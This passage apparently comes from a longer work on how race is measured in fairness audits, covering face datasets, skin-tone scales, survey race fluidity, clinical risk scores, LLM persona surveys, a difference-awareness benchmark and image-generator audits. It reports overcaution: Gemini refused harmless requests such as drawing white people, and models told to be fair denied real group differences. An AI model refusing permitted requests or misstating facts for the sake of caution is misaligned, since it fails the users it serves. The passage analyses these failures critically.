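If a lender approved 50% of a group, and a different measure of race removes 5% of its members, 80% of whom were approved, the group's approval rate falls by 1.6 percentage points. Disagreement over a few people therefore can't create or remove a large gap. But Finlay and colleagues found that American courts recorded only about 15% of Hispanic people as Hispanic. When 85% of a group is missing, the change in its rate is almost 6 times the difference between the whole group's rate and the missing people's rate, so the choice of label can matter a great deal.

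### Four face datasets with the same four races

Face datasets are a good way to test whether annotators apply racial categories consistently. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Zaid Khan and Yun Fu compared four datasets that researchers use to check face recognition for racial bias. All four use the categories Black, white, East Asian and South Asian. Because the datasets contain different photographs, Khan and Fu couldn't compare the labels directly. Instead, they trained a separate program on each dataset to imitate its annotators, then had all four programs label the same faces.

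Each program reproduced between 81% and 93% of the labels in its own dataset, but on average only 72% to 81% of those in the other three. To measure agreement among the programs, Khan and Fu used Fleiss' kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the programs always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. It averaged 0.78 for faces that annotators had labelled Black, 0.73 for East Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for white faces.

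The high figure for Black faces is not necessarily good news. Khan and Fu suspected that the datasets agree about who is Black because they contain a narrow range of Black faces. They collected photographs of people from eight ethnic groups, two for each racial category, and had the programs label those too:

| Ethnic group | Photographs | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 34 | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 27 | 0.94 |
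| Gambian | 46 | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 47 | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | 49 | 0.58 |
| Sardinian | 36 | 0.49 |
| Filipino | 32 | 0.47 |
| Balochi | 27 | 0.35 |

The programs agreed about Gambians but often disagreed about Ethiopians. An audit based on these datasets could report that a face-recognition program works well for Black people after testing it on few people who look Ethiopian. The samples were small and came from the web, so the individual figures are rough, but the differences between groups are large.

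Khan and Fu also tested whether the programs disagreed only because each had been trained on too few faces. They split each dataset into three parts and trained a program on each part. For three of the four datasets, programs trained on parts of the same dataset agreed somewhat more than programs trained on different datasets (average kappa was 3% to 9% higher), even though each had been trained on a third as many photographs. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets' annotators followed different rules. This is plausible, but photographs from one source also tend to share lighting and poses, which could make programs trained on them err in the same way.

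Their other test is more convincing. Two of the datasets contain many photographs of each person, and the programs' racial labels conflicted mostly on particular people, in one photograph after another. If odd angles or bad exposures had caused the disagreement, it would have been spread across everyone.

### From race labels to skin tone

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru sorted faces by skin type instead of race, partly because, as Hanna and colleagues note, they considered race and ethnicity labels unstable. They tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They used the dermatologists' Fitzpatrick scale, which divides skin into six types by how it reacts to sunlight, and grouped the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker.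 IBM's program misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and 0.3% of the lighter-skinned men.

These figures show who got worse results, but not that skin colour caused the errors. Later in 2018, Vidya Muthukumar and colleagues at IBM digitally changed the skin colour in photographs and concluded that it did not drive such programs' errors. Their other tests suggested that the cause was the shape of lips, eyes and cheeks. IBM had an interest in the question, but if the finding is right, simply darkening some of the training photographs would not have solved the problem.

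The Fitzpatrick scale was also an awkward choice. Thomas Fitzpatrick devised it in 1975 to help doctors choose doses of ultraviolet treatment, and at first it covered only white skin. Dermatologists added the two darkest types later, so the scale still makes finer distinctions among light skin tones than among dark ones. In 2022 Google adopted a ten-shade scale by the sociologist Ellis Monk. The following year William Thong and colleagues at Sony proposed also measuring hue, from red to yellow, because two people with equally light skin can differ in hue.

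More shades do not help much if people apply them differently. Many survey interviewers use the Massey–Martin scale, a chart of hands in ten shades, and white interviewers tend to rate Black respondents as darker than Black interviewers do. In *Reliability Concerns in Measuring Respondent Skin Tone by Interviewer Observation*, Hannon and DeFina (2016) compared interviewers' repeated ratings of the same respondents in a national survey and found enough disagreement to question the scale's reliability. Candice Schumann and colleagues at Google reported in 2023 that annotators from different parts of the world also applied Monk's scale in systematically different ways. They advised collecting several ratings of each picture from people in different regions.

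Software can replace the annotator. In *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection*, a study of women's basketball, Colombe, Krumer and colleagues (2025) used a program to find the skin in one photograph of each player and referee and calculate its lightness, from 0 (darkest) to 100 (lightest). The procedure is repeatable, but the result still depends on the lighting in the photograph.

Their figures also show that skin tone corresponds only loosely to race. The Black players' lightness ranged from 21 to 71 and the other players' from 42 to 79, so a player with a lightness of 60 could belong to either group. An audit by skin tone can therefore detect colourism, the worse treatment of darker-skinned people, even when everyone involved is Black. But it puts a pale Korean and a pale Swede in the same group, so it would miss an employer who rejects only the Korean.

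### Labels that change after prison or unemployment

*Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States* (Saperstein and Penner, 2012) follows people over 19 years using the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which began in 1979 with 12,686 people aged 14 to 22. After most interviews, the interviewer recorded the respondent as Black, white or other, without any instructions on how to decide.

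The race that interviewers recorded changed at least once for one in five respondents. After people lost their jobs, they were more likely to be recorded as Black and to identify as Black. After they married, they were more likely to be recorded as white and to identify as white. Saperstein and Penner had reported in an earlier paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does incarceration make people black?* (2010), that people who had been in prison were also more likely to identify and be seen as Black.

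If this is right, changes in labels exaggerate inequality between the groups. When successful people leave a category and unsuccessful people join it, its average income falls even if nobody's income changes. Saperstein and Penner give the example of Anatole Broyard, a *New York Times* book critic who left his Louisiana Creole family behind and lived as a white man. His earnings, and his children's, counted towards the white average.

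The figure of one in five makes the labels seem less consistent than they were, because the survey recorded the interviewer's judgement in 17 different years. If interviewers made a random mistake in 1.3% of interviews, about 20% of respondents would have at least one label that didn't match the rest.

Rory Kramer, Robert DeFina and Lance Hannon argued in 2016, in *Racial Rigidity in the United States*, that such mistakes could also explain the pattern. It is not obvious how random mistakes could make job loss look like a cause of racial change, but an invented example shows how. Take 8,000 white and 2,000 Black people whose race never changes, and interviewers who record the wrong one 2% of the time. Between two interviews, 5% of the white people and 10% of the Black people lose their jobs. Now consider only those whom the first interviewer recorded as white:

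| | Lost their job | Kept their job |
|---|---|---|
| White people | 392 | 7,448 |
| Black people recorded as white by mistake | 4 | 36 |
| Share whom the next interviewer records as Black | 3.0% | 2.5% |

Black people in this example lose their jobs more often, so people whose race was recorded wrongly the first time make up a larger share of those who lost their jobs. The next interviewer classifies most of them correctly. A researcher who compared the two columns would conclude that losing a job raised a person's chance of becoming Black by a fifth, although it had no such effect on anyone.

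In their reply, *Still Searching for a True Race?*, Saperstein and Penner offered evidence against this explanation. The sociologist Aaron Gullickson, who had written about racial fluidity with Saperstein, examined the dispute with a computer simulation in *Racial Fluidity, Social Status, and Measurement Error*. Whether mistakes can explain the whole pattern depends on how common they are and whether they are really random, and the example above can't show either.

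Two other criticisms limit the finding more. According to the Russell Sage Foundation, which supported the original research, Richard Alba and colleagues found that most of the changes involved Hispanic and mixed-race people, while non-Hispanic Black and white people showed "very little fluidity". Hannon and DeFina re-examined the earlier paper on prison, called its results "extremely fragile", and found that interviewers who met respondents in prison were no more likely to record them as Black. Changing labels will probably have little effect on an audit that compares only non-Hispanic Black and white people, but an auditor who studies Hispanic people should expect many of them to be labeled with different races in different years.

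### Which measure best predicts inequality?

Sociologists have compared measures of race by checking how well each predicts income, health and similar outcomes. Howell and Emerson's comparison has an uncomfortable result for anyone who thinks a more complex measure is always better. Howell and Emerson (2017), in *So What "Should" We Use?*, took a national survey from 2006 that had asked about race in unusual detail and had deliberately included extra Black, Hispanic and Asian respondents. They classified the same people in five ways and tested which classification best predicted household income, education and self-rated health. Contexts' *Measuring Race to Measure Inequality* describes the five:

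| Measure | How it classifies people |
|---|---|
| Census | Seven races, with Hispanic origin left out |
| Combined | The census races plus Hispanic |
| Pentagon | White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or Native American |
| Triracial | White, "honorary white" or "collective Black" |
| Skin tone | A colour rating, whatever the person's ancestry |

The pentagon, which the historian David Hollinger named, predicted inequality best overall, and skin tone predicted it worst. Contexts infers that inequality is tied to membership of a racial group and not to appearance. That inference is too strong, because if interviewers rated skin tone inconsistently, it would predict everything less well, and part of its weak performance could be noise. A single scale from light to dark also can't capture differences between groups of similar colour. Still, the result shows that researchers who replace racial categories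 with skin tone can miss much of the inequality they want to measure.

In *Measures of “Race” and the Analysis of Racial Inequality in Brazil*, Bailey, Loveman and Muniz (2012) used a national survey that recorded race in six formats. They showed that Brazil could have a white or a Black majority, depending on the format. The racial income gap was larger when interviewers classified people than when people classified themselves.

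In the most thorough recent comparison, *A Roadmap for Inequality Research*, Williams-Baron and Saperstein (2026) returned to the survey that began in 1979. They turned its four measures of race into 29 variables and used each to predict wages, salary, unemployment, depression and school discipline, separately for women and men. They compared the results mainly by AIC, a score that rewards a good fit and penalizes every extra category. A difference of ten points counts as very strong evidence for the variable with the better score.

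No race variable performed best in every comparison. A detailed variable based on the origins people reported in 1979 was the best in seven of the ten AIC comparisons. The survey's default race variable, which its user guide recommends, was never the best and trailed the best alternative by 11 to 71 points. Its makers combined the interviewer's impression with the father's race, the language spoken at home and a list of Spanish surnames, and told interviewers to count people of Filipino descent as Hispanic.

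This seems to contradict Howell and Emerson, but they couldn't have found that such detail helps, because none of their five measures had nearly as many categories. The extra detail helped most with Hispanic people. Among Hispanic women, those of Cuban origin earned the most and those of Mexican origin the least. In 16 of 30 tests, predicting the same average outcome for everyone produced smaller errors than distinguishing Hispanic people from everyone else.

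The choice of measure also changed some conclusions. Black men's predicted unemployment was about 26% higher when Williams-Baron and Saperstein used men's self-reported race from 2002 instead of either earlier measure. They suggest that the later answers did better partly because people gave them closer to the time of the unemployment. But even the best measures left most of the variation unexplained. For wages, the measure with the best AIC explained 4% of the variation among women and 10% among men, so a measure can have a clearly better AIC but improve prediction only slightly.

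### A gap inside a broad category

A broad category can hide unequal treatment even if every label in it is correct. Suppose 1,000 qualified applicants belong to one racial category. A lender accepts 90% of the 800 who belong to one subgroup and 60% of the 200 who belong to another. The rate for the whole category is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%

If the lender also accepts 84% of qualified applicants in the comparison group, equal opportunity holds exactly. The smaller subgroup's acceptance rate among qualified applicants is still 24 points lower than the comparison group's. The lender turns down 80 of the subgroup's 200 qualified members. At an 84% acceptance rate, it would turn down 32.

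The metric also depends on the relative sizes of the subgroups in the local population. In a city where the two subgroups are equally large, the same lender, with the same acceptance rate for each subgroup, would accept 75% of the category and show a gap of 9 points. Measuring the subgroups separately solves this problem but requires more data. With only 100 qualified applicants in the category, 20 would belong to the smaller subgroup, and the margin of error on its rate would be about 21 points, so an auditor could easily miss a 24-point gap.

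Hospital records show that differences within racial categories can be large. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) uses records of about 418,000 emergency department visits by 201,000 patients at a Boston hospital. Patients could report a broad group, such as Asian, or a more specific one, such as Korean. The researchers tested five scores that predict whether a patient will be admitted, die or need intensive care, or return within three days. They calculated four measures of accuracy for each of four broad groups and 26 narrower ones.

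Movva and colleagues trained scores on the hospital's own records and compared 12 combinations of outcome and accuracy measure. In nine, accuracy varied more among subgroups of the same broad group than among the broad groups, sometimes more than twice as much. Small groups produce erratic figures, which could have created this result, so the researchers repeated the comparison after shrinking the broad groups to about the size of the subgroups. Accuracy still varied more among subgroups in the same nine combinations.

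Some of the variation comes from differences in base rates, which were also the source of the dispute over COMPAS. The false positive and false negative rates varied with the base rate, which here is how often doctors admitted patients from each subgroup. Brazilian patients, whom the hospital's system counts as white, were admitted less often than white patients in general, and the score missed more of those who were admitted. The scores' ability to rank patients by risk also varied among subgroups, but this was unrelated to the base rate. Even the urgency rating that nurses give patients on arrival was a better guide to their risk for some subgroups than for others.

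The comparison is limited because a standard deviation across subgroups gives 586 Portuguese patients as much weight as the 117,403 who reported only that they were white. It measures how much subgroups differ, not how many patients a broad category misdescribes. The records contained no specific group for 92% of white patients' visits and 83% of Black patients' visits, so most of those patients remained in one large and probably mixed subgroup.

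### Fouls in women's basketball

Few if any audits of algorithms have repeated the whole analysis under several definitions of race, but Colombe and colleagues did so for human referees. An earlier study had found that referees in the NBA, the American men's basketball league, called more fouls on players of another race. The study received wide press coverage in 2007, and the bias then disappeared. Colombe and colleagues asked how the publicity affected referees in the women's league, the WNBA, where they expected to find no initial bias. Their data covered 505 players, 69 referees and 2,359 games from 2004 to 2014.

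They classified everyone as Black or not Black twice, first with a program called FairFace and then with human raters, and also used the lightness of each person's skin. All the measures agreed that there was no detectable bias before 2007. For the four seasons from 2007 to 2010 the results were:

| Measure | Effect on fouls per 40 minutes | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race according to FairFace | −0.18 | 0.14 | 0.205 |
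| Race according to human raters | −0.26 | 0.13 | 0.046 |
| Race, only where the two agree | −0.26 | 0.14 | 0.063 |
| Each point of difference in lightness | −0.020 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

The first three rows show how a Black player's foul count changes, relative to other players, when a crew with no Black referees replaces an all-Black crew. Players averaged 4.6 fouls per 40 minutes. A negative number means referees called fewer fouls on players unlike themselves, which Colombe and colleagues interpret as overcorrection after the publicity. This effect had worn off by 2011 to 2014.

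At the usual p-value threshold of 0.05, a researcher with only FairFace's labels would have reported no effect, and one with only the human raters' labels would have reported overcorrection. But the two estimates, −0.18 and −0.26, differ by less than either standard error, and FairFace and the raters agreed on 94.8% of people. FairFace classified 23 referees as Black and the raters 27. Since each referee worked about 20 games a season, reclassifying a few of them changes the racial make-up of many crews. The results give little reason to think that the two sets of labels measured different things.

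The lightness measure gives the clearest result. It does not fully isolate skin tone from race, although Colombe and colleagues argue that it does. Black players had an average lightness of 45 and the others 64, so a large difference in lightness between a player and a referee often means a difference in race as well. An effect is also easier to detect with a measure that has many values than with a yes-or-no label. To find out whether referees responded to colour or to race, the researchers would have to put both in the same regression, or compare darker and lighter Black players.

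### Telling noise from a second dimension

Averaging several ratings of a person's race will reduce error if the labels disagree because one is mistaken. But if the labels record different things, such as how a tenant identifies and how a landlord perceives the tenant, the average doesn't describe either one.

Williams-Baron and Saperstein found that combining people's self-reported race with interviewers' impressions of it usually predicted outcomes better than using either alone. For example, the predicted rate of school suspension or expulsion for women who identified as Black fell from 29.2% to 21.9% once the researchers accounted for whether interviewers had always seen a woman as Black. They suggest that teachers' perceptions of race help explain who gets punished. But the interviewers recorded most of their impressions years after the women had left school, so these are only indirect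 evidence of how teachers saw them. Better prediction also doesn't show that the two labels measure different things, because two imprecise measures of the same thing can predict better together than either does alone.

Williams-Baron and Saperstein acknowledge that their analysis can't separate the two explanations. That would take several measures of race, each recorded at least three times. The sociologist David Heise showed in 1969 why the third time matters. Let r₁₂ be the correlation between the labels from the first and second interviews, and so on. If the labels are equally reliable each time and the mistakes are independent,

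reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

Suppose the racial labels from each interview and the next have a correlation of 0.90. If the labels from the first and third interviews also have a correlation of 0.90, reliability is 0.90 and all the disagreement is noise, because a longer gap produced no more disagreement. If that correlation is 0.81, reliability is 1 and the labels accurately recorded something that was changing. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with only two interviews. The 1979 survey has 17 rounds of interviewers' labels, so researchers could try this comparison for observed race, but respondents identified their own race only twice, in answer to different questions.

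Researchers can also compare how the same person is treated under two labels, as Gera and Pierson did with traffic stops. If officers had recorded the wrong race at random, they would have searched the same drivers equally often under either label. They searched these drivers more often when they recorded them as Hispanic, which suggests that at least some of the disagreement between labels was connected to how officers treated the driver. A search may sometimes have influenced the label, since an officer may fill in the form afterwards. A police force could rule this out by having officers record the driver's race before they decide whether to search.

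## Race in language models and image generators

A generative model learns from text and pictures, not from a table with a race column. Race comes up when a user types a label such as "a Black woman", or when the model has to draw a person whose race the prompt doesn't specify. Researchers can then check whether the model treats the label in line with the attribute view, as a fixed trait that comes with fixed opinions and looks.

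### Models in place of survey respondents

Some researchers and companies now survey language models instead of people, because a model answers in minutes and costs little. They tell the model to answer as a member of a particular group. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested how well this works for 16 identities. These covered race (Black, white and Asian people), gender, age and disability, along with four combinations such as Black women and white men.

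In the summer of 2023 they collected 100 answers per identity and question from each of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models. They also recruited 3,200 people in the United States, some to answer as themselves and others to imitate a group they did not belong to. The questions covered what it is like to be a member of the group in America today, opinions on political topics such as immigration, and whether certain messages are offensive.

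Wang and colleagues expected the models to resemble outsiders imitating a group, because online text seldom records its author's race, and someone else may well have written a text that mentions "an Asian person". For race, the result was clearest for white people. When the question was what it is like to be white in America, the models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to white people's own accounts in 23 of 24 comparisons (six measures of similarity for each of four models). Non-binary people and people with impaired vision also stood out on this question. For white people, the figure was only 15 of 48 on the political questions, and the researchers found no such effect on offensive messages.

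Their explanation is that white Americans see their own race as the norm and rarely mention it, so much of the text about being white comes from other people. This fits the relational conception quite well, because what a model learns about a race depends on who has had reason to write about it.

When the researchers used the name "Darnell Pierre" instead of the label "a Black man", most models' answers moved closer to those of real Black respondents but did not fully match them. The technique helped less with white names. Names appear next to what people write about themselves more often than racial labels do.

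The models' answers also varied less than people's on nearly every measure and for nearly every identity. When Wang and colleagues sorted the answers into five options, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three. The researchers attribute this uniformity to training that rewards a model for producing the most likely text. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, did not solve the problem. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 began to produce nonsense, and its answers still varied less than people's on three of the four measures.

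The answers for White men were also too uniform, so a fairness metric that compared the variety of answers between groups could easily miss the problem. Wang and colleagues consider this uniformity more harmful to groups such as Black Americans, whom others have often portrayed as all alike. Their judgement is reasonable given that history, but their measurements do not establish it.

A company that only wants a language model to produce a wide range of reactions to a product may not need racial labels. Short invented biographies, personality types and zodiac signs produced at least as wide a range of answers as race, gender or age did, and they avoided some of the caricature that those labels produced. For example, when asked to comment on a friend's post, GPT-4 opened with "Hey sis" as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" as a white man.

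### Do newer models exaggerate group differences?

Wang and colleagues predicted that newer models would have the same faults if companies kept training them in the same way. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models with real answers to an American survey and an international one. Identity predicted opinion far more strongly in the models' answers than in the real ones. For example, political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% among simulated ones. The larger models were no better. The American prompts included race, but the bank figures are for political leaning, so the distortion for race could be smaller.

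Chen and colleagues present this as the opposite of the worry that models flatten minorities. The two findings are compatible, however, because uniformity within groups makes group membership look more important. If B is the variance between the groups' average answers and W is the variance within the groups,

share explained by group = B / (B + W)

Suppose two equally large groups differ by 0.4 points on average on a five-point question. Each group's average is 0.2 from the overall mean, so the variance between groups (B) is 0.04. If answers within each group have a standard deviation of 1, the variance within groups (W) is 1, and group membership explains about 4% of the total variation. If a model reproduces both averages exactly but reduces the standard deviation within each group to 0.2, W falls to 0.04 and membership explains 50% of the variation, an error that a researcher comparing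 only the averages would miss.

The models also exaggerated the gaps between groups to two to four times their real size, so lack of variety is not the whole explanation. For the international survey, their predictions of individuals' answers were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than those of a simple statistical baseline that used the same demographic details.

Researchers have since made simulated survey answers more faithful by training models further on survey data or by basing each simulated person on an interview, according to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026). Both methods need records from real respondents, so they save less of the work that simulation was meant to avoid.

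### When the right answer differs by group

Angelina Wang, who led the survey study, also led the 2025 benchmark of difference awareness, which tests whether models can tell when different groups call for different answers. It has eight sets of 2,000 questions each. In each set, half the questions require the model to distinguish between two groups and half require it to treat them alike.

Four sets are factual. For example, a shop that bans headgear may forbid a job applicant to wear a baseball cap, but American law requires reasonable accommodation for a hijab. The other four depend on values. One concerns who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party, and the expected answer is a white American but not a Lakota. Another concerns efforts to increase a group's numbers in an occupation. In two examples given by Zhang and colleagues, the expected answer is to support such an effort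 for Black postsecondary teachers, who are underrepresented, but not for Black or white sewing machine operators, whose numbers are fairly balanced.

Let N be the number of questions that call for a distinction, and a the number of these on which the model picks the right group. Let f be the number of questions calling for equal treatment on which it wrongly singles out a group. Then

difference awareness = a / N

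contextual awareness = a / (a + f)

A model that correctly draws 600 of 1,000 warranted distinctions, and also draws 200 false ones, scores 0.6 for difference awareness and 0.75 for the share of its distinctions that are correct (600 of 800). Random guessing scores about a third on both measures. A model that always answers "both the same" scores 0 for difference awareness, although it would get a perfect score on most older tests, which reward identical treatment.

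Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored highest on two popular bias tests, at 0.95 or more out of 1, but seldom scored above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias usually lowered difference awareness. For example, a model that had correctly stated that women were overrepresented in an occupation would reply that neither sex was when told to be fair. Instructions to pay more attention to differences led the models to make more distinctions where none was due.

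A model with a nearly perfect score on the older tests still got facts about groups wrong, which is good evidence for the complaint that fairness tests treat groups as interchangeable. But treating groups the same is the right answer to half the questions, so the results do not show that it is the wrong standard in general. The value-based sets are open to dispute. For example, someone who opposes affirmative action would mark "no effort for either group" as correct for teachers too. Wang and colleagues accept this, and let users leave out any set whose values they reject. Their scores also combine race with sex, religion and disability, so readers cannot tell from them how the models did on race alone.

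The benchmark also does not assign fixed characteristics to each race. Its expected answer about Black teachers, for example, depends on how many there are, and would change if universities hired more of them.

Newer models still struggle to tell whether a distinction is justified. Zhang and colleagues included GPT-5.6-Luna, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in their October 2026 tests, and first asked each model only that question. The right answer was yes half the time, but GPT-5.6-Luna answered yes to 97% of the questions on affirmative action and 11% of those on cultural appropriation. Kimi-K2.6 answered yes to almost none of the questions on cultural appropriation. The models seem to have applied one answer to a whole topic instead of judging each case, though the researchers' names for the two options, "Liberty" and "Difference", may have added to the confusion.

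Scores can also depend heavily on the prompt. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports results for Llama 3.2 (3B), a small model, under 22 versions of the instructions. On the set about offensive phrases, the model's difference awareness score ranged from 0.02 to 0.44.

### Assigning race to people who do not exist

Sociologists distinguish several dimensions of race, but only observed race and phenotype apply to people in generated pictures, who cannot report a race and have no ancestors. An auditor can have people or software label the faces, measure skin colour, or compare the pictures with one another.

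*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) used the last method, citing Benthall and Haynes, among others, on the harm that fixed categories can do. The researchers first had three generators (DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion) draw people at work from 68 descriptions, which combined 17 ethnic terms with four for gender. A program converted each of the 2,040 pictures into a list of numbers and grouped the pictures into 24 clusters by similarity. The researchers then generated pictures for 146 professions and recorded which cluster each one resembled most. For 40% of the profession pictures, this was a cluster mainly of pictures from prompts for white men or for people of unstated gender.

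To compare the pictures with American employment figures, they counted a cluster as Black if "Black" was among the four ethnic terms most common in its prompts:

| Professions ranked by share of Black workers | Actual share | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 4.7% | 6.6% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Middle fifth | 10.5% | 7.3% | 8.1% | 3.4% |
| Highest fifth | 22.1% | 16.8% | 16.1% | 4.5% |

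DALL-E 2 generated few people who resembled its images of Black people, whatever the occupation. The other two generators matched the actual share of Black workers across occupations more closely, but showed too few in the occupations where Black workers are most common.

The method still relies on racial categories, although it does not label any single picture as showing a Black person. The researchers took their ethnic terms from the US census and added synonyms, and they needed the word "Black" again to interpret the clusters. One of the clusters they counted came mostly from prompts for Southeast Asian, Black, Indigenous and multiracial people, so the figures in the table probably overstate how many pictures a viewer would call Black.

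### Audits of current image generators

Recent audits have mostly gone back to assigning racial labels. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell. They wrote 150 prompts that named an occupation, a place or a surname, such as "a person from Baltimore", and generated 100 pictures for each. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to assign every face to exactly one category: white, Black, Asian, Hispanic or other.

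Two of the researchers labelled 300 of the pictures themselves. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.79 with each other and averaged 0.72 with Gemini. For Hispanic faces, agreement among all three was only 0.46. Gemini tended to label faces Hispanic that the researchers saw as white, which is unsurprising, since Hispanic people can have any appearance.

Mucher and colleagues compared the labels with census figures for each occupation, place and surname, using the total variation distance:

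TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P(x) is the share of pictures with racial label x, and Q(x) is the census share. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. The distance between P and Q is 0.3 whether a model draws 20% Black and 80% white people or the reverse. Like the gap in a group fairness metric, the distance does not show which group is underrepresented.

Stable Diffusion's pictures were furthest from the census, with an average distance of 0.45, compared with 0.31 for each of the others. But Imagen underrepresented Black people the most. Gemini labelled only 172 of Imagen's roughly 15,000 pictures as Black, and Imagen fell short of the census on every prompt where the Black share was above 5%. Stable Diffusion also produced the darkest and most varied skin tones. On a lightness scale from 0 to 100, its Black figures averaged 32, compared with 50 for Imagen's.

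In all three models, the Black faces resembled one another more than the faces in other groups did. This is similar to the uniform survey answers, but the software that compared the faces may be partly responsible, because a program that is worse at telling Black people apart would also rate their faces as more alike.

Mucher and colleagues note that about 5% of American lawyers are Black. They do not claim that pictures should match the census, and they let schools and other buyers decide whether a picture of a lawyer should reflect the 5% figure or a more equal future.

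The results are starker when the prompt includes no occupation or name. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) used four prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", to get 1,600 pictures from each of two models, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5. A face-analysis program classified 96% and 97% of the people as white. It found 38 Black people in GPT's pictures and none in Gemini's. The people in Gemini's pictures still had darker skin on average, perhaps partly because most were women, whom the model often drew with blusher. Measuring only skin tone would therefore have made Gemini look more inclusive than GPT. *BiasIG* (2026), an audit of eight older open models, found that most were fairly balanced by sex but not by race.

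### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024 Google suspended pictures of people in its Gemini app, three weeks after launching the feature. Gizmodo (2024) describes the outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people. Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since a user who asks for football players probably does not want them all to have the same ethnicity. But Google had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong, he wrote, and the model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Google said it never intended this.

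Critics of Gemini's image generator called Google "woke", according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024), and Elon Musk alleged "racist, anti-civilisational programming" (Eastern Mirror, 2024). Others saw a well-meant but imperfect attempt at variety, according to Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation*.

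The figures for DALL-E 2 suggest that Google was responding to a real problem. But a user who is refused a picture of a white vet, when the same request for a Black vet succeeds, has a legitimate complaint whatever Google's motives were. The pictures of Black Nazis also troubled people who want more attention to race, because such images obscure whom the Nazis persecuted. Wang and colleagues open their benchmark paper with this case, as an example of failing to recognize when groups differ.

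Google's tuning of Gemini meets the first part of Omi and Winant's definition of a racial project, because it interpreted race as something that can vary freely from one picture to the next. Whether it meets the second part, distributing resources along racial lines, depends on what counts as a resource. Their definition includes cultural resources, and a place in pictures that millions of people see could be one. If so, Google was trying to distribute it more evenly. If only money, rights and opportunities count, the tuning was not a racial project. The broader reading seems closer to what Omi and Winant meant, but it also makes almost any decision about casting or illustration a racial project.

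Whether Musk's word "racist" fits is a separate question that depends on the definition. Under Omi and Winant's test, racism must create or reproduce domination, which three weeks of faulty pictures hardly did. People who define racism as unequal treatment by race can still call the refusals racist.

Two years later, Balestrio found no Black people among 1,600 pictures from a newer Google model. This shows that the default Google had set out to correct remained in at least one of its products. It does not prove that Google gave up its earlier aim, because the 2024 tuning was part of the Gemini app and the audit used Google's developer service.

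### The 2025 order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order on the language models that federal agencies buy. Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025) quotes him saying that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), cites one model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and another that would celebrate the achievements of every race except white people.

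The order allows agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and prioritizing historical accuracy. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). New contracts must include these terms, and a vendor that breaks them and fails to fix the violation must pay for removing its model. Although the best-known example involved pictures, the order applies directly only to models that produce language. It left the White House budget office to advise agencies on whether to extend the principles to other kinds of model.

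Supporters can point to its limits. It does not apply to the private market, lets vendors comply with the second principle by disclosing their instructions to the model, and permits partisan judgements that a user asks for. It also forbids developers to build in partisan views of any kind. Supporters can argue that a government that pays for a model is entitled to accurate answers and equal treatment of every race.

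Critics can object that the order is not neutral about race. Its description of DEI includes the concepts of systemic racism and unconscious bias, alongside the distortion of facts. But whether employers or police forces disadvantage Black Americans is partly a factual question that researchers have evidence on. A cautious vendor might train its model to avoid the subject, which would conflict with the order's first principle, truth-seeking. Supporters could reply that this principle protects any answer the evidence supports.

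The order clearly interprets race, since it treats some explanations of racial inequality as ideology. It also distributes resources in the form of federal contracts, but it divides them among companies according to how their models behave, not among racial groups. To call it a racial project in the full sense, one would have to show that the models agencies buy under it serve some races better than others. Omi and Winant might answer that colour-blind policies usually have such effects, but they would still need evidence that this order does.

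An agency could use the factual half of the difference-awareness benchmark to check the first principle, because a model loses points on those questions for denying real differences between groups. The affirmative action questions would be harder to use, because a model with full marks on them would recommend an effort to recruit Black teachers, and the officials who wrote the order might well call that DEI.

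## Medical formulas that used race as an input

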